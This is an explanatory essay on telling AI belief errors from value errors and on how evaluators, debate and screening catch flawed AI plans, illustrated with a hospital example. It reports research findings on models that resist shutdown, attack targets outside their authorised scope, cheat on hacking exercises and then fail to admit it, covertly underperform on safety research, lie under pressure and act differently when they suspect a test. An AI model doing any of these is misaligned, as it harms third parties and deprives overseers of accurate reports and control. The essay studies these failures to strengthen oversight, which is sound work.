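OpenAI had separated ability from inclination in a similar way five years earlier, in its paper on Codex, a model that completed code a user had begun. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) proposed a sufficient condition for calling such a model misaligned. A model that gives the user B when they would prefer A is misaligned if it can produce A and can also distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

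Under one test of misalignment, a model has an ability even if it doesn't normally show it, for example because the ability appears only with the right prompt or a small amount of further training. The result therefore depends on whether researchers can find a way to get the better answer, and failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Researchers tested Codex by putting examples of code before each new problem, some correct and others with subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code. It was capable of better code, since it did better on the same problems after correct examples. The gap between its performance after correct and buggy examples was larger in larger models.

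This makes sense because Codex was trained to predict what came next in existing code, and a file with bugs in it is likely to contain more. A larger model is better at noticing that pattern, so it was also better at continuing in the same bad style. It was doing well at what its training had rewarded, but the user wanted something else. Codex could also make ordinary competence errors, which generally became rarer as the models grew.

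### Lying and being wrong

A false statement can come from a false belief or from a willingness to deceive. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced MASK, a test that separates the two. They first ask neutral questions to find out what a model takes to be true. Then they put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say otherwise, such as a job in public relations for a company with something to hide. They compare its statement under pressure with its earlier answers, and separately compare those answers with the truth.

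For the hospital's proposer, the results might look like this when Plan A in fact causes 4 deaths:

| Answer to a neutral question | Figure in the plan it wants approved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Accurate and honest |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Inaccurate but honest |
| 4 | 0.4 | Accurate but lying |
| 0.4 | 4 | Inaccurate and lying, though the figure is true |

The lie in the last row would be an odd one, but it shows why checking figures against the death register doesn't measure honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Many leading models that scored well on tests of truthfulness lied readily under pressure. Adjusting a model's internal activity to favour honesty helped somewhat.

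MASK assumes that a model's answer to a neutral question reveals what it believes. A model that had a reason to lie both when asked neutrally and when pressured would be classed as honest but misinformed. The pressure also comes from an instruction, so the model may tell some of these lies because it is playing the role it was given. Such lies are still a problem for anyone relying on the model's statements, but they don't necessarily show that it has a general aim to deceive.

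Invented answers are harder to classify. The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that when a model makes up a fact, it usually could have said "I don't know". Training rewarded it for guessing, because a guess is sometimes right, but not for admitting ignorance. On this account, the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, but it answers anyway because its goal was misspecified. A better-informed model would have to guess less often, but it would still guess when it didn't know the answer. One reader objected that the essay stretched "misalignment" to cover ordinary software failures. Even if that is right, rewarding the model for admitting ignorance would be a different fix from teaching it more facts.

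### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

If a model answers the same question many times, the pattern of its mistakes may also be informative. In Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, the researchers split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error incoherence. Suppose the hospital repeatedly asks three AIs what weight to put on a death, and the right answer is 20:

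| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2 | 324 | 0 | 324 | 0% |
| Half 2, half 20 | 11 | 81 | 81 | 162 | 50% |
| Half 2, half 38 | 20 | 0 | 324 | 324 | 100% |

The researchers applied the idea to multiple-choice tests, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, using a suitable measure of distance for each. They usually took at least 30 answers to each question. They wanted to learn whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently.

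Their most robust result is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were more incoherent in the long attempts, although the two groups were about equally accurate. A critic suggested that this might reflect the questions more than the models, since a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible. Deliberately giving models more room to reason slightly reduced error incoherence for all but one of the models tested. This fits the critic's suspicion, since it suggests that length itself doesn't make errors more incoherent.

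Within the Qwen3 family of open models, larger versions made fewer errors overall. The errors that remained were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As they made the networks larger, bias fell faster than variance. They took this to mean that, as models get larger, they learn the right target sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

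A critic objected that a consistent error caused by inability is different from one caused by inclination. The small networks missed the lowest point because they weren't capable enough, not because they had a different target. The same problem arises in the hospital example. An AI with the right weight and a fixed false forecast of 0.4 deaths proposes Plan A every time, so its error is all bias, as is that of an AI with w = 2. The method would put both in the category that the researchers associate with misalignment.

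One of the researchers replied that inability can itself cause a consistent tendency, and asked what further distinction the critic had in mind. This answer is reasonable for predicting whether a model will fail in the same way twice, but it is not enough for repairing the model, because these two AIs need different repairs.

The critic also pointed out that error incoherence is a ratio, and that a very capable AI could have tiny errors that were almost entirely variance and still pose a serious danger. The researcher thought that would be a much better situation, since an AI whose bad behaviour varied between attempts would struggle to pursue a bad goal for long.

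Hägele and colleagues revised how they presented the work, conceding that "incoherence" had misled people, who might take it to mean making many mistakes or contradicting oneself within a single answer. In the revised blog post, they refer to incoherence in errors and report an "inconsistent relationship" between a model's intelligence and its error incoherence. They still conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for, but they warn that AI may also coherently pursue badly chosen goals that people did train for.

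That warning matters more for the reduction claim than the main result. The paper divides bias into two parts: how far the model departs on average from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what the designers intended. The researchers think the second part was negligible in their own tasks. Where it isn't, they worry that it will come to dominate, because the variance and the first part of the bias both shrink as models improve. If the hospital's training rewards a weight of 2, a more capable AI will give answers closer to 2, but an error of 18 will remain however capable it becomes.

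Averaging a model's answers reduces inconsistent mistakes. The researchers averaged up to 32 answers to a question and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. A hospital could average a model's forecasts in this way before acting on a plan. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that every answer shares, including one that several models make.

### Which safety scores rise with capability?

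In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of many models a single capability score that summarised its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then checked how closely the models' results on various safety tests followed that score.

Scores on several safety tests were closely correlated with models' general capability. These included a test of recognising widely shared moral judgements and a test of avoiding common misconceptions. A model can do well on either by knowing more about people or the world. Other results did not reliably improve with capability, including sycophancy and models' choices in text games that rewarded unethical acts. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were less safe because they knew more.

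Ren, Basart and colleagues were mainly concerned that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Their results also suggest that a model's moral judgements can improve along with the rest of its knowledge while its conduct under temptation stays the same. The evidence is only correlational, and newer models often have both more ability and more safety training, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

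In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then tried to fit a utility function to each model's choices. Larger models had more consistent preferences. They were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a single utility function predicted their choices better.

Some of those consistent preferences were bad. In its choices, GPT-4o valued the lives of people from some countries well above those of people from others. Larger models were also less willing to let people change the models' values. The preferences of different models became more alike as the models grew. Similar training data is a likelier explanation for this than better-informed models converging on the truth about value, which would support the reduction claim. Some of the shared values were also ones that no developer would have chosen on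 purpose.

These findings depend on how well a forced choice reveals a preference. A model with no preference still has to pick an option, so small effects of wording could look like values. The findings are compatible with Hägele and colleagues' work, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make erratic mistakes on a long task.

Among more recent models, greater capability still hasn't reliably brought better conduct. AISI gave five leading models 475 attempts each at hacking exercises with clear rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of cheating:

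| Model | Share of attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between the rates and capability, and thought the details of each model's training mattered a good deal. It treats the rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

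Help Net Security reports in *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) that some models considered whether an action counted as cheating and went ahead anyway. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models called their actions wrong less than half the time.

Two tests of the newer OpenAI models gave opposite results. OpenAI built one after an incident in which its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The test gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. But in AISI's supply-chain test, Astra attacked outsiders far more often than Sol. OpenAI may have fixed one form of the behaviour without fixing the general tendency. Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI later cancelled the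 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not stay within its authorised limits well enough.

### Models that suspect a test

Astra may also have done well on OpenAI's test because it recognised that it was being tested. Models increasingly mention that they might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Transformer, an AI news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra raised the possibility much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an independent testing group, concluded that this made its own tests of Astra much less useful. OpenAI found still more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

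A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change what it does. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, described by The Decoder, models took more covert actions when researchers removed thoughts about being in a test from their reasoning, and fewer when researchers added such thoughts.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 10 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of evaluations, the evaluators will measure a rate of 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.36 per cent. In ordinary use, where it may have little reason to suspect a test, the rate could be close to 10 per cent.

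For such a model, a false belief keeps a value error from affecting its behaviour. Convincing it that nobody is testing it would correct the belief but make it behave worse. Similarly, the agent in Xu and colleagues' model reports a security flaw only because it overestimates the chance of detection. But suspicion of being tested doesn't always improve behaviour. Mythos 5 used the idea that its targets were simulated as a reason to attack them. Evaluators therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that every model behaves worse when it isn't being tested.

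### Which changes removed which errors

All the experiments are subject to that uncertainty, and the entries for the older models may not hold for newer ones.

| Error | What removed or reduced it | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in factual and moral knowledge | Greater general capability | |
| Scattered answers to the same question | Averaging many answers; larger models, on easy questions | Larger models, on the hardest questions |
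| Resisting shutdown to finish a task | Saying that shutdown outranks the task, and how to comply | For Grok 4, a plain instruction to allow shutdown |
| Attacking targets outside the task | A more explicit statement of what was in scope, which helped but was not a complete fix | Recognising that the action was out of scope or would harm real people |
| Cheating on hacking exercises | Probably differences in training | Greater capability; reasoning about the rules |
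| Secretly doing worse work on safety research | Subtracting the effect of one training dataset | A more capable model; a warning to be careful, which made it worse |
| Continuing buggy code with more bugs | Correct examples in the prompt | Larger models, which had a wider gap; an instruction to write correct code |
| Lying under pressure | Adjusting internal activity, which helped somewhat | Larger models with more accurate beliefs |

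## What can an AI evaluator catch in an AI proposer's plan?

An AI evaluator has to judge a plan before anyone acts on it, using the plan, its own knowledge and whatever standard people have given it. It usually can't reword the proposer's instructions, retrain the proposer or run it a thousand times, as researchers can when they want to know why a model failed.

### Separate systems for proposing, judging and acting

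In Drexler's open agency model, this review is a routine part of using AI. People state the goal in a prompt, and several generative models each write different plans for it. Other systems compare and criticise the plans, and still others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a fixed budget and schedule, while monitors watch the results and people revise the plan. The model is an alternative to the usual picture of a dangerous AI, in which a single system has its own goals, makes plans that nobody can read and carries them out itself.

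Most plans are discarded, with little loss. The proposer must write each plan out in full so that other systems can act on it, which means critics can read it too. Drexler thinks a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

Separating the proposer from the evaluator reduces the damage that imperfect alignment does. A hospital AI with w = 2 can't send patients home itself. It can only submit Plan A, which harms nobody if the evaluator rejects it. This protection depends heavily on the evaluator, and Drexler asks for evaluation that is "diverse" and "independent". The model can't ensure this, because it describes roles and leaves open which systems fill them. Drexler points out that dividing the labour does not divide the competence, and that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of the roles. If the hospital used the same AI model for both roles, the evaluator would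 judge the plan using the proposer's weight on deaths.

### What a proof leaves out

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stronger check than a critic's opinion. In its design, a world model describes what the AI's output would cause, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the output meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. In this design, a belief error is a fault in the world model and a value error is a fault in the specification.

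The proof can allow for the possibility that the world model is wrong. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of being safe in reality. If the model has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong each day, the policy's probability of being safe for a year is at least 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69 per cent.

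A wrong specification is harder to allow for. Suppose the hospital's managers specify that a plan must cut waits by at least 25 per cent and cause at most 5 extra deaths a year. The world model correctly predicts 4 deaths under Plan A, and the verifier proves that the plan complies. But the board would never have accepted more than 1 death, and the 5 came from an old document that nobody reread. The verifier works from the plan, the world model and the specification, and all three would be the same at a hospital that did accept 5 deaths. Its verdict would be the same too, so even a careful proof can't reveal that 5 was the wrong number. A wrong forecast can eventually be checked against the death register.

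Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications are hard to write, and warn that a proxy for something like "harm" may work well in normal situations but fail once an AI optimises for it. They suggest using several specifications, or assigning a probability to each, which helps only if one of them is about right. They also want society to decide collectively, where possible, which risks are acceptable, and they expect AI to help by criticising specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. Plan A is such a case, because a limit of 5 deaths and a limit of 1 give different results for it. The board could settle the conflict in a minute, but only if somebody had thought of the second limit.

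*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a successor to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes agents that learn a world model that can be formally analyzed, so that they can detect and correct departures from their specification. If the specification set a limit of 5 deaths, this would catch a plan that causes 6, but it would not correct the limit. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate prediction alone does not make a system safe. Yu finds that errors can also enter when the system evaluates the predicted outcomes, which is the step that a wrong weight on deaths would affect.

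### Why better forecasting helps so little

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of the proposer's plans contain a belief error, another 10 per cent contain a value error, and none contains both. The evaluator has good data and misses only 20 per cent of the belief errors. But it had the same training as the proposer and has much the same values, so it misses 90 per cent of the value errors.

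| Evaluator | Uncaught belief errors | Uncaught value errors | Plans with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10% × 20% = 2% | 10% × 90% = 9% | 11% |
| Misses only 2% of belief errors | 0.2% | 9% | 9.2% |
| Misses 70% of value errors instead of 90% | 2% | 7% | 9% |

Making the evaluator ten times better at catching belief errors helps slightly less than making it a little better at catching value errors. The hospital might not notice this, because if it judges its evaluator by comparing forecasts with outcomes, it will see uncaught errors fall from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent and conclude that the review is nearly perfect.

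A second evaluator may not help much, because it may miss the same errors as the first. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the engineer's rule that if two redundant parts each fail at most one time in n, both fail at most one time in n², but this rule requires the failures to be independent. Two independent evaluators that each miss 20 per cent of belief errors would together miss 4 per cent, while two copies of the same evaluator could still miss 20 per cent.

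The result depends mostly on the 90 per cent figure. That figure isn't absurdly high, given that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research, but whether it is realistic depends on how much the evaluator and the proposer have in common.

### How alike are AI mistakes?

Two models that are both wrong often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent for random choice. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random choice. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87 per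 cent of the questions that both got wrong.

An evaluator that marks answers by its own knowledge will pass any mistake it would have made itself. The researchers found that AI judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. So a weak evaluator may reject a strong proposer's best plans and approve some of its bad ones.

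Another of their tests is closer to a question of priorities. Twenty models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with a person's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Some of that may come from quirks in the human ratings, which would make all the models seem to err in the same direction, and the researchers acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. But they also simulated 20 employers who each chose a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent.

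Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions, once as multiple choice and once for a written answer. Nine judges marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge:

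similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. A similarity of 0 means the two models being compared agree no more often than that, and 1 means they always agree.

Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they remained significant for all nine judges. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

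Across 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. The evidence is correlational, and all these models date from early 2025 or before.

Newer models still make many mistakes that an evaluator could share. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65 per cent on average in the October 2026 round. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the group's standard for employees.

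### Do AIs disagree about priorities?

Most of this evidence concerns questions with right answers. Models' answers about priorities differ a good deal, which suggests an evaluator from another developer might miss fewer than 90 per cent of value errors.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had AI models write over 300,000 requests in which two legitimate values conflict. In one, a user wants a punchy paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve leading models from four companies replied, and another AI scored from 0 to 6 how far each reply favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. Some of the differences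 were between companies. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models stressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

The researchers wrote the requests to be difficult, so ordinary plans would probably cause less disagreement. A hospital can conclude from a disagreement only that at least one of its AIs is wrong. An evaluator with a different wrong priority will catch some of the proposer's value errors, but it will also reject good plans.

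Evaluators still disagreed when they were all given the same written standard. Zhang and colleagues asked three models to judge whether 5,000 replies complied with OpenAI's published guidelines. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 per cent as a problem, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36 per cent each. On average, two judges agreed on about 72 per cent of replies. Two judges who each flagged 40 per cent of replies at random would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 per cent of them, so the models' agreement above chance was only (72 − 52) / (100 − 52) = 42 per cent of the maximum possible.

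Most of the disagreements were about what the guidelines meant. For example, a rule against inaccuracy doesn't settle whether an omission counts. One parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The judge o3 passed the reply because everything in it was true, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because a curriculum that leaves out two well-established theories is not factually reliable.

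Disagreements between models can help find faults in the standard itself, which a proof can't do. All five OpenAI models broke the guidelines on 0.7 per cent of the requests where they disagreed least, and on 9.7 per cent of those where they disagreed most. When the researchers read the cases, they found conflicting rules. For example, one rule requires a model to assume the best about users and another requires it to withhold risky information, so no answer fully complies when a risky question might come from a genuine researcher.

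The method works less well when the models agree. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the guidelines require them to present any point of view on request. Comparing the models with one another would not have raised the values question of whether the refusal or the guideline is at fault.

### Critics who leave the problem to each other

An evaluator that could recognise a bad plan may still not check for one. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and Matthews, 2026) found that teams of AI agents can behave less safely than a single agent, and that peer criticism and coordination in a group chat did not reliably help. Much of the problem came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check for system-wide safety problems, and more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. More capable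 models did not show a clear improvement. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on one task and the smallest on another.

Two changes did restore the safer behaviour: making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, and having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification. A hospital should therefore give its evaluator the explicit job of rejecting plans, rather than just inviting several AIs to comment. But if an AI coordinator with the proposer's priorities writes the specification, the team may conscientiously apply the wrong standard.

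### A standard from somewhere else

An evaluator that has the hospital's weight on deaths can catch a proposer's wrong weight, even if the evaluator's own weight is just as wrong. It applies the hospital's weight of 20 to the proposer's forecast for Plan A, gets −50 and rejects the plan.

The number has to come from outside the training that the two AIs share. It could come from the board, a regulator's published figure or a survey of patients. An evaluator that asks itself what a typical hospital would want is still relying on that training. The board should choose the number before it sees any plans, so that a persuasive proposal can't influence the choice. A number leaves less room for interpretation than a principle, as the judges of the home-school curriculum showed, though people will still argue about what counts as an extra death.

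Without a standard, the evaluator can still look for contradictions. Goel and colleagues recommend consistency checks for AI evaluators, and these also work on a proposer. Preferring Plan A to Plan B makes sense only if 30 − 4w is more than 10, so w must be below 5. Suppose that last month the same AI refused to close a clinic when the closure would have cut waits by 10 per cent and caused one death. That refusal makes sense only if w is above 10. If the forecasts are right, no single weight explains both choices, and the evaluator has found an error without knowing the proper weight. However, it won't know which choice was the mistake, and an AI that always uses w = 2 will pass the check.

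The evaluator can use the same arithmetic to help the board, by reporting that Plan A beats Plan B only if one death matters less than 5 percentage points of waiting time. Many people who couldn't say how much weight a death should get would know at once that this is too little.

An AI proposer sometimes gives a consideration the wrong weight because it is mistaken about the facts. Such a weight is what Sen calls a non-basic judgement, one that depends on factual assumptions. An evaluator can correct it by checking those assumptions as well as the plan's forecasts, but only if the proposer states its actual reasons for the weight.

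### An evaluator that only forecasts

A hospital could also have the evaluator only forecast each plan's consequences and let the board weigh them. The evaluator would forecast 4 extra deaths and a 30 per cent cut in waits for Plan A, and no extra deaths and a 10 per cent cut for Plan B. As long as the forecasts are honest, it makes no difference to the choice whether the evaluator thinks a death is worth 2 points or 20.

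Suppose the board misses 30 per cent of value errors once it has good forecasts. Uncaught errors then fall from 11 per cent of plans to 5 per cent, with belief errors making up 2 points and value errors 3. Better forecasting now also removes a larger share of the uncaught errors. If the evaluator misses only 2 per cent of belief errors instead of 20, the total drops to 3.2 per cent, a cut of more than a third.

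A board can't read hundreds of plans a week. The evaluator can shorten the list without weighting the consequences, by dropping each plan that another plan beats on every consequence in its report. It has to keep plans that trade one consequence against another.

One objection is that choosing which consequences to report is itself a value judgement, because no report can include them all and someone must decide which ones matter. Plan A, for example, might also exhaust the families who care for patients sent home early, leave junior doctors with less practice and lengthen the ambulance queue at the next hospital.

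The objection is right, but evaluators need to agree much less about values to report a consequence than to weigh it. An evaluator that gives deaths a weight of 2 and one that gives them a weight of 20 would both report them. Only an evaluator whose goal leaves out deaths would fail to mention them. A forecast-only evaluator therefore protects the hospital well against wrong priorities but less well against misspecified goals.

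The board can reduce the remaining risk by writing the list of consequences itself, letting patients and staff add to it, and asking follow-up questions. Making the list longer doesn't require a view about how much each item matters, but a longer list takes more attention to read. If the evaluator puts the most important items first to save the board time, the list again reflects the evaluator's own weights. The wording can also reflect them, since "4 extra deaths a year" and "a negligible change in survival" may describe the same forecast.

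The evaluator's honesty is hard to check because the hospital sees the results only of plans it adopts. If the evaluator forecasts 12 deaths for a plan that would have caused none, the board rejects the plan and nobody learns that the forecast was wrong. An evaluator could therefore deliberately block plans with false pessimistic forecasts, and those errors would never appear in its record. The hospital could get a second forecast from a system with different data, or try some rejected plans on a small scale where that is safe.

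### Can a debate settle it?

Two AIs could also argue the case in front of a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. The AIs defend opposite answers and each is rewarded for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, which would let the judge settle questions too hard to answer alone.

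Debate between AIs is well suited to factual disputes. Suppose one AI claims that Plan A will cause 0.4 extra deaths a year and the other claims 4. The second points out that the first used ward records, which leave out patients who die at home. The judge can check this against the civil death register without understanding the whole forecast. But if both AIs learned from the ward records, both may miss these deaths, even with a strong incentive to win. Goel and colleagues suggest studying how similarity between models affects debate. The disappointing results for mutual critique in AI teams don't settle whether debate works, because teammates have less to gain from exposing each other's errors than opponents do.

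If the AIs instead debate whether a death should count for 2 points or 20, much of the argument may still be factual. One side can show that the other has misjudged how long the patients would have lived, treated two similar plans differently, or left the families out of a forecast. Once the AIs agree on all of that, the judge has no record to check and must rely on their own values. A judge who counts a death as 2 points will choose Plan A even after a fair debate.

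Training may make this worse, because an AI that is rewarded for winning learns to appeal to the values its judge already has. A human board is a better judge of its own priorities than an AI with the proposer's training. But, as Wei Dai fears, wrong arguments can still persuade a board. The opposing AI has a strong incentive to expose such arguments, so hearing from both AIs is better than hearing from one adviser, but only if the board can recognise a flaw once it is pointed out.

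### Why the winning plan is often the worst one

The 11 per cent estimate for uncaught errors rests on the assumption that plans reach the evaluator at random and pass or fail independently. In an open agency, the proposers write many plans and the evaluator picks the one it rates highest, so the evaluator's errors matter more.

Suppose the evaluator uses a weight of 2 and the hospital's own weight is 20. The evaluator then overrates every plan by 18 points for each extra death:

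evaluator's score = hospital's score + 18 × extra deaths

The more people a plan kills, the more the evaluator overrates it. Two further plans show what happens as the proposer searches more widely.

| Plan | Cut in waits | Extra deaths a year | Evaluator's score | Hospital's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A | 30% | 4 | 22 | −50 |
| C | 60% | 15 | 30 | −240 |
| D | 90% | 28 | 34 | −470 |

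If the proposer thinks only of Plan B, the hospital gets Plan B and is satisfied with it. Each additional plan in the table raises the highest score the evaluator gives and makes the result worse for the hospital. The proposer doesn't have to intend this, because choosing the plan with the highest score is enough to cause it.

Rare blind spots become dangerous in the same way. Suppose 1 plan in 100 happens to exploit a flaw in the evaluator's values, and the evaluator gives any such plan its top score. A plan picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of exploiting the flaw. The chance rises to about 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰) for the best-scoring of 10 plans, and to about 63 per cent for the best-scoring of 100.

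Selection also favours plans whose effects the evaluator predicts too optimistically. But those plans do worse than predicted when the hospital carries them out, and the evaluator can learn from that. Plan D produces exactly the 90 per cent cut and the 28 deaths that the evaluator expected, so the evaluator finds no error when it judges the result by its own weight.

Training a proposer on the evaluator's approval is a stronger form of selection, because the proposer learns which plans pass and writes more of them. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra has become very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but one would expect this kind of training to have that effect.

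### Screening with an imperfect standard

Making the evaluator stricter may not be enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) proved that in several simple models, a strict but imperfect screen can still let through a disastrous goal. They imagine researchers who train an agent, test how closely its values match people's, and release it only if it passes. They call the agent's values catastrophic if pursuing them with ever more power would drive the outcome to the worst possible by human values.

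In their first model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and the agent passes the test if it values all but a small share of them exactly as people do. If people regard no state as perfect, some catastrophic set of values will pass any test that allows even one disagreement. They illustrate this with a railway junction that has two switches.

| Trains | Value to people | Value to the agent |
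|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three states out of four but will still choose the crash. With 20 switches there are 2²⁰ (about 1.05 million) settings, so a test requiring 99.9999 per cent agreement would still allow one disagreement, which could be about the worst crash. The test can be looser if people regard some states as perfect, because an agent with catastrophic values then has to misjudge every one of those states as well as the worst one.

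In a second model, the states vary continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box, and the agent passes if it is rarely wrong by more than a small margin. No test of this form is strict enough. Cross and colleagues start with people's own values and add a spike at the worst state, so that the agent rates that state the best. They can always make the spike narrow enough that the agent still passes.

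In their third model, the agent has the wrong priorities. It cares about everything that people care about, and in the right direction, but may trade one thing for another at a different rate. Cross and colleagues proved that if people would hate an outcome in which nothing can get better without something else getting worse, some agent of this sort would aim for that outcome. They give the example of a restaurant AI that values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. All four hospital plans are outcomes of this type, since each shortens waits further only by causing more deaths. An AI that wants fewer deaths can therefore still choose Plan D, and an evaluator that checks only whether the AI cares about deaths will pass it.

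The theorems show that catastrophic values can pass, but not how often they would. Cross and colleagues admit that the spike is not a natural thing for an AI to learn, and they expect most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. So the results are no reason to give up on screening, but they suggest that the danger depends on both how hard the system searches and how well people have tested it.

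Cross and colleagues therefore recommend designs that limit the search. One is the quantiliser, which picks at random from the top-scoring share of the options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose a proposer writes 1,000 plans, 10 of which exploit the evaluator and get its highest scores. An evaluator that takes the top plan is certain to pick one of the 10. If it picks at random from the top 100, the chance is 10 per cent. The drawback is that the hospital also usually misses the best of the other 990 plans.

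Dalrymple and colleagues limit the search differently, by requiring a specification that a plan can satisfy completely. A plan that causes no extra deaths and cuts waits by at least 8 per cent passes, and the proposer gains nothing by looking for a more extreme one.

A quantiliser protects against plans that exploit the evaluator only if such plans are rare before selection starts. If the proposer has learned from the evaluator's past approvals, 100 of the 1,000 plans might exploit it, and all of the top 100 would then be bad choices.
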